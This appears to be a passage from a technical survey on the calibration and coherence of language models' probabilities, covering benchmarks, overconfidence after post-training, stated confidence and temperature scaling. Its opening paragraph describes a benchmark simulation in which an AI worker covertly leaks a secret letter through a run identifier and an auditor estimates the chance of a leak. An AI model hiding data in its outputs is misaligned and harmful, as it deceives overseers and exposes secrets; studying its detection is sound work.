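In those problems the prompt contains the numbers, which is rare for a support ticket. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, wrote simulations in which the text contains only evidence, but the researchers can still compute the exact probability. In one, an AI worker may be leaking a secret letter by placing it at a fixed position in a 16-letter run identifier. It does so half of the time. Otherwise all the letters are random. Suppose the auditor knows only that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and the letter at the relevant position is h. A leak would always put a letter from that range there, while chance would do so 8 times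 in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+8/26}=\frac{26}{34}=0.765$$

The models have to infer this rule from 25 earlier cases with known outcomes. Dai and colleagues score each answer by its KL divergence, which is its expected log loss beyond that of a perfect forecaster. A perfect answer scores 0, and an answer of 0.79 when the true probability is 0.50 scores about 0.20.

In a simulation of peer review, Jev's mean score improved from 0.248 with no earlier cases to 0.203 with 50, while GPT-5.6 Luna's worsened from 0.199 to 0.411. Among 16 models given 25 cases each, GPT-5.6 Terra scored best on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored best on the leaks and on a simulation of loan defaults. Many of the best results for the price came from typed decision models. A model with a poor score may have learned the wrong pattern or reported the wrong confidence in what it learned.

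### Whether related probabilities fit together

Most real questions have no known probabilities, but a model's probabilities for related questions must still be consistent with each other. Suppose a model puts the chance that a ticket belongs to billing at 0.7 and the chance that it doesn't at 0.6. The two should add up to 1, so at least one is wrong. Someone who used them as prices for two bets, each paying 1 if it wins, would pay 1.30, get back 1, and lose 0.30 whatever happened. Probabilities that avoid such contradictions are called coherent.

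Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, checked the coherence of Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items. In 100 of them, a first sentence may imply a second one, contradict it or leave it open. The other 60 are medical research questions, with the answers affirmative, negative and inconclusive. For each of the three labels, the researchers asked whether it applied ($s_k$), whether it did not apply ($n_k$), and whether one of the other two applied ($d_k$). A tenth question asked which label applied and gave a probability for each ($c_k$). The prompts said that exactly one label was right, so the answers should satisfy

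$$s_k+n_k=1,\qquad \sum_k s_k=1,\qquad d_k=n_k,\qquad s_k=c_k$$

The results for the first condition, over 480 pairs of questions, were:

| | Jev | Qwen, next-token probabilities | Qwen, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 off | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 | 6.7% | 41.7% | 11.9% |

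Qwen's next-token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs. A program that acts on such answers would behave differently depending on whether its developer had put "not" in the question.

A very confident model has an advantage in this test, because probabilities such as 0.99 and 0.01 leave little room for contradiction. Li and colleagues therefore also compared pairs in which Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities, and Jev was still more coherent than Qwen's next-token readout. But Jev's violations were about five times what its variation between identical requests would produce. When Jev was asked about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and its probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 between the yes/no and choice formats.

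Jev's violations were concentrated where it was uncertain, so the values that matter most for spotting a near tie are the least dependable. If $s$ and $n$ add up to 1.20, at least one of them is wrong by 0.10 or more. A developer can average $s$ with $1-n$, which turns $s = 0.7$ and $n = 0.6$ into 0.55, but the result is consistent without necessarily being right. A model that gave every label 1/3 and every negation 2/3 would pass all four conditions without using the text.

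Other typed decision models have similar problems. Feng (2026) ran 12,000 coherence tests on 21 open models in *JevBench*. This JevBench is separate from the set of labelled questions in AnyJev's tests. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Most gave the same answer whatever other questions were in the batch, but many gave a proposition and its negation probabilities that didn't add up to 1.

Coherence can also fail between a broad question and a narrow one. A model's probability for "refund" should equal its probability for "billing" multiplied by its probability for "refund" given that the ticket is about billing. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, describe Joy's test of Laya, which compared probabilities computed this way with the direct ones. On average, between 42% and 69% of the probability would have had to move to different options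 to make them agree. On one dataset, the two-step method raised accuracy by 9.2 points but worsened calibration, increasing the ECE from 0.046 to 0.124.

### Lists with no right option, or several

When every option on a list is wrong, no distribution over the list is correct. A model can reasonably favour the least bad option. A flat distribution would be a useful warning that none of the options is right, but probability theory does not require it.

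Munot's results suggest that developers shouldn't count on that warning. When he removed every correct option from the lists, Jev's mean top probability still ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, depending on the dataset and the remaining options. GPT-6 Luna Decisions could refuse, and did so on 46% of the lists he filled with random options.

The three models chose an added "none of the above" option in 93% to 100% of cases when the other options were random. The option worked less well on legal cases with no violation, where the other options were real articles of the convention. Jev chose it in 37% of those cases and d1 in 7%.

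When several options are correct, a model can rank the options well and still give them misleading probabilities. One question asked which of two tennis players was older, and Jev was told to choose every passage that supports the answer. The players' dates of birth were in different passages, so both passages were necessary, but Jev gave one a probability of 0.93 and the other 0.07. Across all such lists, the average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities for correct options was 55 to 74 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Correct options may differ in relevance, so these gaps aren't all errors, but the results with identical copies show that relevance can't fully explain them.

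Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, studied how models spread probability among the options they don't rank first. They took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and read the letter probabilities of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each answer, they recorded the top probability and the residual entropy, which is the normalised entropy of the remaining options after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1.

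Residual entropy measures how evenly probability is spread among the options below the top one, not how close the top two are. It is almost exactly 1 for both the payout ticket and the vague ticket, because their lower options have nearly equal probabilities. It is 0.14 for the coding agent's request, where the probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01.

The benchmark averages ranged from 0.49 for CommonsenseQA to 0.57 for ARC. But the correlation between models on individual questions was near zero, so Song and Park use residual entropy only to describe whole benchmarks. This also makes one model's residual entropy poor evidence that a question has several plausible answers. One likely reason for the low correlation is that the top probability was often close to 1, particularly on these two benchmarks, so tiny differences determined how the remaining probability was split among the other answers.

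Song and Park also replaced the right answer with "No Answer". This tests whether a model can recognise that the remaining options are wrong. Because "No Answer" is now the right option and should get nearly all the probability, a model can pass without producing a flat distribution.

### Human disagreement as the target

People sometimes disagree about a label for good reasons, and the share who choose each option is then a natural target for a model's probabilities. Li and colleagues took 100 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each pair. The labels in their sample had a median entropy of 1.11 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three options. A split of 65, 30 and 5 people has about the median entropy, so a model that gave a probability of 0.97 to even the most popular label would greatly understate the disagreement on a typical pair.

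The question "Which label applies?" could mean which label a given person would choose or which label most people would choose. If 60 of 100 people choose a label, the chance that another person would choose it is about 0.60, while the chance that most people would choose it is close to 1. A model that gives the label a probability of 0.97 may therefore be right about the majority, even though 0.97 is far from the share of people who chose it. To test the spread, the tester should ask the model for the share of people who would choose each label.

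Dai and colleagues point out that human labels give only an estimate of the true probabilities, and that this estimate can also depend on how researchers collected the labels. With 100 labels split evenly between two options, the standard error is 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a model giving one option a probability of 0.97 is overconfident, but not to separate two models whose answers to one question differ by 3 points.

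Surveys and elections offer larger samples. Duan and colleagues had models predict a person's answer to a survey question from their demographic profile. Across 277,500 predictions, Jev was right 37.7% of the time, and the best model was right 40.4% of the time. People with the same profile often answer differently, so no model could get close to 100%. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities matched the actual split of answers.

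Duan and colleagues used an early version of their own decision model, SII-Decision-27B, to simulate voters in the 2024 US presidential election. It predicted each state's winner about as well as ordinary language models did, but made larger errors in the vote shares. Overconfidence can produce this pattern. If 55% of a group prefer one candidate and every simulated member votes for the likelier choice, the simulation gets the group's winner right but gives that candidate 100% of the vote. Duan and colleagues link the errors to the kind of overstatement they had measured in Jev. The link is plausible but indirect, because a different model simulated the voters, and that model also had a partisan lean, which would distort the vote shares even without overconfidence.

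## Benchmark studies comparing letter probability with accuracy

Few benchmarks come with known probabilities, so researchers check whether answers with a top probability of about 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The share of correct answers was close to 80% for large base models shown lettered options, and lower for most chat models. For Jev, it is close to 80% over a large pool of questions, but far from 80% on some datasets in that pool.

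### Base models with lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They took questions from MMLU, every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench (a large and varied collection of tests), and smaller sets such as TruthfulQA, which is designed to mislead models. The largest models were well calibrated on all of these, and calibration improved with size.

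The calibration plots cover every option, not only the top one. When a model gives an option a probability of 0.05, that option should be correct one time in twenty, and this roughly held for the largest models. However, the researchers computed ECE from the top option alone.

The good results depended on showing the model the lettered options before it answered. BIG-bench's default format, in which an option can take several tokens, gave worse calibration. Including five worked examples in the prompt improved calibration, but the examples came from the same test as the question, which may help more than examples from elsewhere would. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

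Across the BIG-bench tasks, accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation. A model could score badly on a task and still be well calibrated, which is expected if it spreads its probability across the answer choices on questions it can't answer.

All four models came from one developer and shared one training recipe, so the study is close to a sample of one. It also concerns base models, which few people use directly. The researchers looked briefly at versions trained on human feedback, whose probabilities seemed miscalibrated, although fitting a temperature corrected most of the error.

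### Chat models after post-training

Post-training means instruction tuning and the other steps that turn a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. This is a cleaner test than comparing two different models, because both versions share the same original training. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* cites the report as evidence that post-training tends to degrade calibration.

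Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, showed how widespread the problem was by testing 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, with two prompt wordings and up to 6,000 questions per benchmark. The model wrote a short reply, and software found the answer letter in it and recorded that token's probability. This method avoids the mismatch between first tokens and written answers.

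Most of the models were clearly overconfident. The choice between raw and renormalised probabilities mattered a great deal in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, but the values recorded here were raw, and renormalising them would only have made these models look more overconfident.

The probabilities still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, particularly in the stronger models. These are six of the fourteen, with averages over the benchmarks and wordings:

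| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC and −0.21 with calibration error. The second is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The probabilities of more accurate models tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better, but they were not reliably closer to how often the models were right. One exception to the trend was Mixtral, which was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but had probabilities that were much worse at picking out its errors.

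Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its own uncertainty without erasing it. They didn't test the base versions of their models, so their claim about fine-tuning's effect rests on a comparison with Kadavath and colleagues' results.

### Why post-training raises the top probability

The main explanation is the one that Wagner and Abend illustrate with a biased coin: training that rewards the best answer pushes probability towards that answer. The reward formula from that example also shows why the order of the confidences can survive. Take a question with two options, and suppose a calibrated base model gives its favourite a probability of $p$. The expected reward is $p$ for the favourite and $1-p$ for the other option, so the log-odds after training are

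$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 become 0.92, 0.992 and 0.9994. If the model gave equal numbers of answers at each level, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.27. Its AUROC would stay the same, because both terms on the right grow with $p$, so the order of the probabilities doesn't change.

With three or more options, the order of questions by confidence can also change. Suppose the base model gives one question (0.50, 0.50, 0) and another (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). The top probability for the first stays at 0.50 because its two leading options are tied, but the second rises from 0.45 to 0.82. The second answer now has much higher confidence, even though it was less likely to be right. This may partly explain why the confidence of some chat models separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, though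 nobody has shown that real post-training follows the formula closely.

Another cause of overconfidence, according to *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026), is that training and evaluation reward models for always producing an answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, so the model does better by guessing. This explains why models answer when they shouldn't, but it less clearly explains why a letter's probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 when the model has to choose a letter anyway.

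### Jev and two open models on the same questions

The largest recent comparison is the study of Jev on 37 datasets. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues put the same questions to two instruction-tuned open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read their option labels without letting them reason first. The median answer mass was 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma, so a misplaced answer position can't explain the results.

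| ECE | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice questions from 22 datasets, pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Average of 33 datasets, including yes/no questions | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |
| MMLU alone | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.241 |
| Emotion alone | 0.279 | 0.249 | 0.401 |

Gemma's mean top probability on the pooled choice questions was 0.936, but its accuracy was only 0.728. The gap of 0.208 equals its expected calibration error (ECE), so Gemma was overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. Qwen was also post-trained but is far better calibrated, so post-training doesn't always leave a model as overconfident as Gemma.

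Jev's ECE figures of 0.028 and 0.074 come from the same study, and quoting only one could be quite misleading. The 0.074 is the average over all 33 datasets, including eleven of yes/no questions, for which the researchers computed ECE from the probability of "yes". The average over the 22 choice datasets alone is 0.061. Weighting each of these by its number of questions lowers the average to 0.033, because three large datasets supply 63% of the answers and Jev is well calibrated on them. Pooling all the answers from the choice datasets before binning gives 0.028.

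Only the last step, from 0.033 to 0.028, comes from overconfidence in some datasets cancelling underconfidence in others. There was little to cancel among the choice questions, because Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets. Most of the difference comes from the weight of the large datasets, so the spread between datasets matters more to a developer with one new task. Jev's ECE was at most 0.03 on 11 of the 22, but 0.165 on inference questions in mostly African languages and 0.279 on Emotion, where the task is to name the emotion in a short text.

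Errors in opposite directions are easier to see in the yes/no questions. When a request contained a single yes/no question, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 46.5%, but the right answer was yes 51.8% of the time. When a request asked about many labels separately, such as 28 emotions, the average probability was 20.9%, but the right answer was yes only 4.1% of the time. Averaging the two groups would hide some of both errors.

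The same problem can occur within a single dataset. Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties, provides 39% of the pooled choice answers, and Jev's ECE on it is 0.015. Jev's accuracy ranges from 97.2% in English to 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. The ECE for the whole dataset doesn't show whether Jev's confidence matched its accuracy in each language.

Jev's calibration error was largest where its accuracy was lowest, with a rank correlation of −0.83, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' base models. Wrong labels may contribute. The labels in the Emotion dataset, for example, come from hashtags, which may not fit the text. If a tenth of a dataset's labels are wrong, a model that is always right and always 98% confident will score about 90% and look overconfident by about eight points.

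For ranking, the probabilities worked well. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents, Jev's accuracy was 79.7% overall and 96.3% on its most confident half. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of inference between sentences, the three models compare as follows:

| ANLI | All answers | Most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0% | 88.0% |
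| Gemma-4-E4B | 53.9% | 63.2% |

Gemma's most confident half was less accurate than Jev's or Qwen's answers as a whole.

Results on old English-language benchmarks should be read with caution. Jev got 94.3% of MMLU's calculation-heavy questions right and 91.3% of the others, although it writes no working and TypeSafe lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Both open models did worse on the calculation questions than on the others, as did Jev on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev saw MMLU questions in training, although they couldn't confirm it. If so, its good calibration on MMLU is weak evidence of how well calibrated it is on questions it has never seen.

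Their tests with games show how far the calibration of a single version of Jev can shift when the task changes. In blackjack, where Jev only had to choose between taking a card and stopping, its confidence was useful. It made the best choice in 99.9% of decisions with a top probability of at least 0.9 and in 72.7% of those below 0.6, where it was underconfident. Its confidence was useless on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into holes. Only 29.9% of its moves were among the best available, and its mean top probability was 0.70 for those moves and 0.69 for the rest.

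### New questions and reworded rules

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions to avoid memorised answers. Each question states a rule, and software computes the right answer from it. The rule for a support ticket's priority gives 0 to 2 points for urgency, adds one point if the customer is angry and another if the customer has a gold or enterprise account, and caps the total at 4. An angry enterprise customer's request to change an email address scores 3, with one point each for urgency, anger and account type.

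The researchers worded this rule in six ways without changing its meaning and tested each wording on the same 500 tickets. Jev's accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6%. Gemma 4 31B, a larger relative of the Gemma model above, ranged from 64.0% to 71.0% when its answers were read from its option letters, and Qwen3.5-9B ranged from 33.2% to 58.4%. For Jev to be calibrated under every wording, its average confidence would have to rise and fall with its accuracy over a range of about 24 percentage points, and a calibration test with one prompt can't show whether it does.

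To find how much ECE chance alone would produce, Sharma and colleagues drew 200 sets of imaginary outcomes at exactly the model's stated probabilities and computed the average ECE. With 500 questions this floor was anywhere from 0.002 to 0.049, depending on how spread out the confidences were. An ECE of 0.05 could therefore be pure chance for one model and 25 times the floor for another. The next table gives each model's ECE as a multiple of its own floor, and the direction of the error:

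| Model | Priority of a ticket | Kind of attack in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.2, underconfident | 1.8, underconfident |
| Laya, English version | 3.3, overconfident | 5.4, underconfident |
| Gemma 4 31B, option letters | 25.4, overconfident | 6.5, overconfident |
| Qwen3.5-9B, option letters | 1.9, overconfident | 3.1, underconfident |

Laya and Qwen are each overconfident on one question and underconfident on the other, so a single correction for the whole model would improve calibration on one and worsen it on the other. Jev was underconfident on all the ticket and phishing questions, but overconfident on a question about whether a user's message was an attempt to misuse an AI assistant.

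This seems to contradict the 37-dataset study, which tested the same version of Jev and found it mostly overconfident. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the disagreement. Labels computed from a rule contain no annotators' mistakes, and Jev got some of these questions entirely right. A model that is always right can only be underconfident, because any probability below 1 is too low. Emotion and the African-language questions shift the results toward overconfidence.

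Although Jev was underconfident on average, it was overconfident in a test where the input didn't settle the answer. The researchers deleted the line giving the customer's account type, which left two priority levels equally possible. Jev still put an average of 0.89 on its most probable level. Three sizes of Kev, an open typed decision model, divided the probability between levels, and their averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.51.

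### Stated confidence and repeated samples

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree. Both methods work when an interface doesn't return token probabilities.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues argued for the first method in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They found that, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities. This fits the account of post-training above, because the training distorts the probability of the answer's token, but a model may still be able to state a well-calibrated confidence, such as "70%".

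A practical weakness of stated confidence is that models use very few numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B state its confidence on the film reviews of SST-2. It used only eight different values over the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. A user who rejected the least confident 23.6% of answers would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the user would have to reject 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

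The study compared several signals on four classification datasets. It evaluated them by AUROC, ECE and the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the user rejects more and more of the least confident ones. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Signal from Qwen3-32B | AUROC | ECE | Area under curve | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
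| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses, each with a stated confidence | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Average stated confidence of four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |

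Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the token probability and, consistent with Tian and colleagues, is better calibrated. The token probability does better on a separate area-under-the-curve measure, which penalizes stated confidence for its large groups of tied answers. The differences are small and which signal does better depends on the measure, so this comparison doesn't show that either is better in general.

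The last row combines the two. When the model writes "95", the software averages all ten possible digits in each place, weighted by their probabilities. If the first digit is 9 with a probability of 0.8 and 8 with a probability of 0.2, the tens contribute 88 instead of 90. On SST-2, this raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers.

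Agreement among samples came last on all three measures. Four draws give only a coarse estimate. With single letters drawn at temperature 1, an option with a probability of 0.90 comes up in all four draws 66% of the time, and one with 0.97 does so 89% of the time, so the two usually look the same.

This ranking depends on how the points on the accuracy–rejection curve are joined. Four samples allow only a few levels of agreement, so the curve for sampling has only a few points. Many studies join such points with straight lines, as if a user could stop anywhere between them. With straight lines, sampling scores 0.808 and ranks first among the five established methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues use steps instead, because a user has no informed way to reject only part of a group of tied answers. With steps, sampling scores 0.683 and ranks last.

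Results on free-text questions favour stated confidence more strongly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. In four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second's eight, all the samples supported the wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.956 leaves little room for errors with high stated confidence, so the first model must have given lower confidence to some wrong answers that it repeated every time. With so few errors, one or two different answers would change these figures considerably. Stated confidence also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with an equivalent prompt, the stated confidence for 4%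 to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8.

Stated confidence can be worthless on an unfamiliar task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge an author's age from writing and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5's confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o the correlation was negative, meaning they were more confident when wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence hardly varied, averaging 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5. Stated confidence was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

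### What a model learns when trained to judge itself

Training might help models judge their own answers better. Yax and colleagues trained ten open models, nearly all with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own success on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The training target was the probability of the correct option in the model's letter readout. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics not used in training.

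Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with the target (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures don't isolate the effect of training, because the trained models didn't write a number. Instead, a small added component read the prediction from the model's internal activity.

The researchers then asked whether the trained models were tracking the probability of the right option or how concentrated the distribution was, measured as 1 minus the normalised entropy. The two usually rise together, but when a model is confidently wrong, the distribution is concentrated and the right option has a low probability. If the payout ticket actually belonged to technical, the probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would give the right option 0.01, while the concentration would be 0.88.

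On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's self-assessment had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with the probability of the right option. It was accurate for questions that the model reliably got right and far too high for many that it reliably got wrong. On the arithmetic questions, the self-assessment correlated more strongly with the probability of the right option (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). These test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the model could have learned which kinds of sum it tends to get wrong. When models trained on arithmetic answered questions on science or medicine, their self-assessments followed concentration again.

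Anyone with access to the letter probabilities can compute how concentrated they are without training anything. On unfamiliar topics, a trained self-assessment may therefore add little to the letter readout, and both will miss the errors that a model makes with confidence. When Yax and colleagues read the self-assessment's prediction from the middle of the network, before the model had computed its answer logits, it still tracked concentration, so it isn't simply copying the final probabilities. But it lost most of its ability to track the right option.

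## Experiments on recalibration and decision thresholds

The self-assessments that Yax and colleagues trained mostly missed a model's confident errors. Labelled examples can provide information about errors that the probabilities lack. For example, a help desk that has checked where a few hundred tickets belonged can adjust the model's probabilities to fit that record, then decide how high a probability must be for the software to route a ticket without human review.

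### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, $T$, chosen on labelled examples. Software that has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and renormalising. For the payout ticket at $T=2$, this means taking square roots. The square root of 0.97 is 0.985 and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so A gets

$$\frac{0.985}{0.985+0.1+0.1+0.1}=0.77$$

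The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise the log loss on the labelled examples. Suppose 100 tickets all have the payout ticket's probabilities, the model routes 77 of them correctly, and the other 23 are split evenly among the other three teams. The average log loss is 1.08 at $T=1$, 0.79 at $T=2$ and 0.85 at $T=3$. The minimum is very close to $T=2$, where the top probability matches the 77% accuracy. Brom proves that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. But if the model gets every labelled example right, there is no best temperature, because the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero.

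For AnyJev, Zhang and colleagues fitted one temperature per question from 100 to 500 labelled examples. On banking intents, the average ECE was 0.223 after rotation averaging and the label-prior correction, and the temperature reduced it to 0.088. On newsgroups, the temperature reduced it from 0.285 to 0.099.

A single temperature worked less reliably on JevBench, where it was applied to 213 different questions. It lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models but raised Granite-3.3-8B's from 0.270 to 0.301. The rise is small enough to be chance, but the model could also be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Zhang and colleagues note that a single temperature can't correct errors in both directions.

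Temperature scaling also fails on rounded probabilities. Raising 1 and 0 to any positive power leaves them unchanged, so no temperature can adjust the three quarters of Jev's answers in Brom's data that have 1.00 on one option. Brom therefore used Jev's probabilities without rescaling them.

### Mapping confidence to accuracy

Three older methods need only the confidence of each answer and whether it was right, so they work on logs that don't contain the other options' probabilities. Platt scaling fits a straight line to the log-odds of the confidence $c$:

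$$\ln\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{1-c_{\text{new}}}=a\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b$$

Khan and Misri fitted this line to Laya's answers on questions with eleven or more options and got $a=0.25$ and $b=-0.45$. A confidence of 0.999 then becomes 0.78, and 0.90 becomes 0.52.

Histogram binning sorts the labelled answers into bins and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it finds the steps from the data, so that a higher confidence never maps to a lower accuracy. If three groups of equal size, in rising order of confidence, are right 60%, 80% and 70% of the time, it merges the last two and gives both 75%. With few examples, a step may contain only right answers, and isotonic regression then assigns it a confidence of 100%. On a group of 25 yes/no questions, every value Khan and Misri got from isotonic regression was exactly 0 or 1.

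Methods that fit more numbers generally need more labels. Khan and Misri grouped Laya's questions by type and number of options, and counted how many labelled examples per group each method needed to bring the average ECE below 65% of its original value:

| Method | What it fits | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | 10 |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | 20 |
| Histogram binning | One accuracy per bin | 40 |
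| Isotonic regression | As many steps as the data suggest | 80 |

Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling with 40 or more examples per group. With 320, its ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. These counts come from one collection of synthetic questions, so they are only a rough guide. A team with a few dozen labels should probably start with temperature scaling and consider Platt scaling once it has more.

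### One temperature for each kind of question

Khan and Misri published these results in November 2026 as part of a recipe for recalibrating Laya. They tested its English version on 1,065 questions that language models had written and labelled, so accuracy here means agreement with another model's labels. They measured the ECE after fitting by cross-fitting: they fitted each temperature on four fifths of the questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had been tested once.

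| Type of question | Number | Accuracy | Average confidence | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3 to 5 options | 681 | 68.7% | 63.3% | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | 72.2% | 94.7% | 4.20 | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Rating, 3 to 5 levels | 89 | 58.4% | 66.7% | 1.03 | 0.137 | 0.116 |
| Yes/no | 25 | 96.0% | 84.3% | 0.47 | 0.154 | 0.068 |

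The original ECE looked acceptable at 0.073 over all the questions but averaged 0.143 across the four groups, because underconfidence on short lists partly cancelled overconfidence on long ones in the overall figure. The errors in the two smallest groups could be due to chance. A single temperature fitted to all the questions was 2.43. It flattened the answer probabilities for short lists, which were already underconfident, and raised the overall ECE to 0.173. Separate temperatures for the groups lowered their average ECE to 0.073.

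Laya's settings explain part of the problem. It already divides its logits by a stored temperature for each group before it returns probabilities. The stored temperature for long lists was 0.1006, which the software raises to its minimum of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the logits, which sharpened the probabilities for the group that most needed flattening. The amount of flattening this group needs is uncertain, because the fitted temperature varied from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on which tiny number replaced the zeros in the logged probabilities, although the ECE after fitting hardly changed.

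The corrections carried over only partly to new sets of questions. The 1,065 questions came from seven sets, and when Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six and tested them on the seventh, the average ECE of the groups was 0.099 instead of 0.073. The error rose on two of the seven sets, from 0.058 to 0.092 on questions in twelve languages and from 0.143 to 0.156 on ratings of urgency. Khan and Misri also tried the recipe on 33 versions of Laya, most of which they had trained themselves. It helped 31 with random splits but only 21 with a whole set held out.

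The number of options is a proxy for whatever makes the model overconfident. Among questions with three to five options, average confidence was 22 points below accuracy in Japanese and 15 points above it in Arabic, so one temperature can't correct both. Khan and Misri also cite Teke's 2026 experiment with a Turkish typed decision model, in which a temperature lowered the calibration error on the development questions but raised it from 0.027 to 0.045 on held-out support questions. A developer should therefore check a fitted temperature on questions from a source not used to fit it.

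### Training for calibration

Instead of correcting the probabilities afterwards, developers can train the model to produce better ones. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *UniJev*, compared several ways of doing this. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on labelled questions about texts, images and videos, then continued from that point with each of five existing recipes based on rewards, and with a method of their own called CORA. The table shows three of the five recipes and CORA:

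| Further training | What it optimised | Image ECE | Video ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| GRPO | Whether the answer was right | 0.114 | 0.183 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Log score of a separately stated confidence | 0.107 | 0.178 |
| CtR | Brier score of the option probabilities, then rewards | 0.025 | 0.054 |
| CORA | Distance from the accuracy of similar answers | 0.030 | 0.052 |

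The two recipes not shown also raised both errors. None of the five changed accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points on any kind of question.

GRPO's result fits the biased coin example, since rewarding right answers pushes probability towards the most likely option. Rewarding Doubt uses a proper scoring rule, but applies it to the model's reply to a second question about its confidence. That reward doesn't require the option probabilities to match the chance of being right, which may be why they became overconfident. CtR applies the Brier score directly to the option probabilities before its reinforcement stage.

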